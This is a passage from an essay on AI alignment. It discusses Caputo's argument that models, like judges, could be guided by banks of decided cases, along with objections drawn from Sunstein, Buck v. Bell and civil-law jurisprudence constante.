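The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2026) makes a broader argument for cases in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares AI models with judges because both have to apply general instructions to situations nobody foresaw. A developer can tell a model to be "fair", but the model will interpret the word according to its training data, in ways that are hard to predict. A collection of decided cases shows what the developer means by fairness, so the model's later decisions should be easier to predict.

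Cases also let people agree on a verdict without agreeing on why it is right, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". One person may condemn missing the wedding because family comes first, and another because promises matter. In a society with many moral views, agreeing on verdicts may be easier than agreeing on principles.

Caputo also sets out serious objections. Any two cases have endless similarities and differences, so a model needs some theory of which similarities matter, and it can't get that theory from the cases. Sunstein replies that general theories are too inflexible and that firm judgements about particular cases should take priority, but he concedes in later work that some theory is necessary.

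If nothing constrains the choice of analogy, a judge can choose whichever one leads to the preferred result. Caputo discusses *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes used analogies to support the ruling. Sunstein defends analogical reasoning by arguing that Holmes really reasoned from a very general principle, the public welfare, and failed to test it against all the relevant cases. This is a fair criticism of Holmes, but it also shows that a judge can cite cases without being constrained by them.

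A University of Washington project aims to guide AI with a collection of cases. Experts choose which features matter, such as a user's age, and a language model writes variations of each case that differ in those features. Members of the public then judge how an AI should respond. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, objects that the experts' choices exclude other people's views about what matters. An AI guided by these cases may also generalise from them in ways nobody predicted, and covering every possible distinction would take far too many examples.

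Caputo proposes combining the two approaches. People would first choose principles and then judge cases that a language model had written to test them. When people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict on a case, developers would store it as a fixed point for later decisions. Caputo reports no experiment, so we don't know whether this would make a model more predictable. Each stored case would at least have some evidence of agreement behind it, which a single crowdworker's label lacks.

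The essay also mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a weaker doctrine of precedent in civil law systems such as France's. There, past decisions gain authority only after a long series of courts has decided similar cases the same way. This seems a better model than the common law rule for most moral case banks, because their labels usually come without reasons and often from very few people. The drawback is that a new subject stays unsettled until enough cases accumulate. The brother's wedding could still be the closest comparison for the friend's wedding, but it should decide the verdict only if many people had independently judged similar absences the same way.
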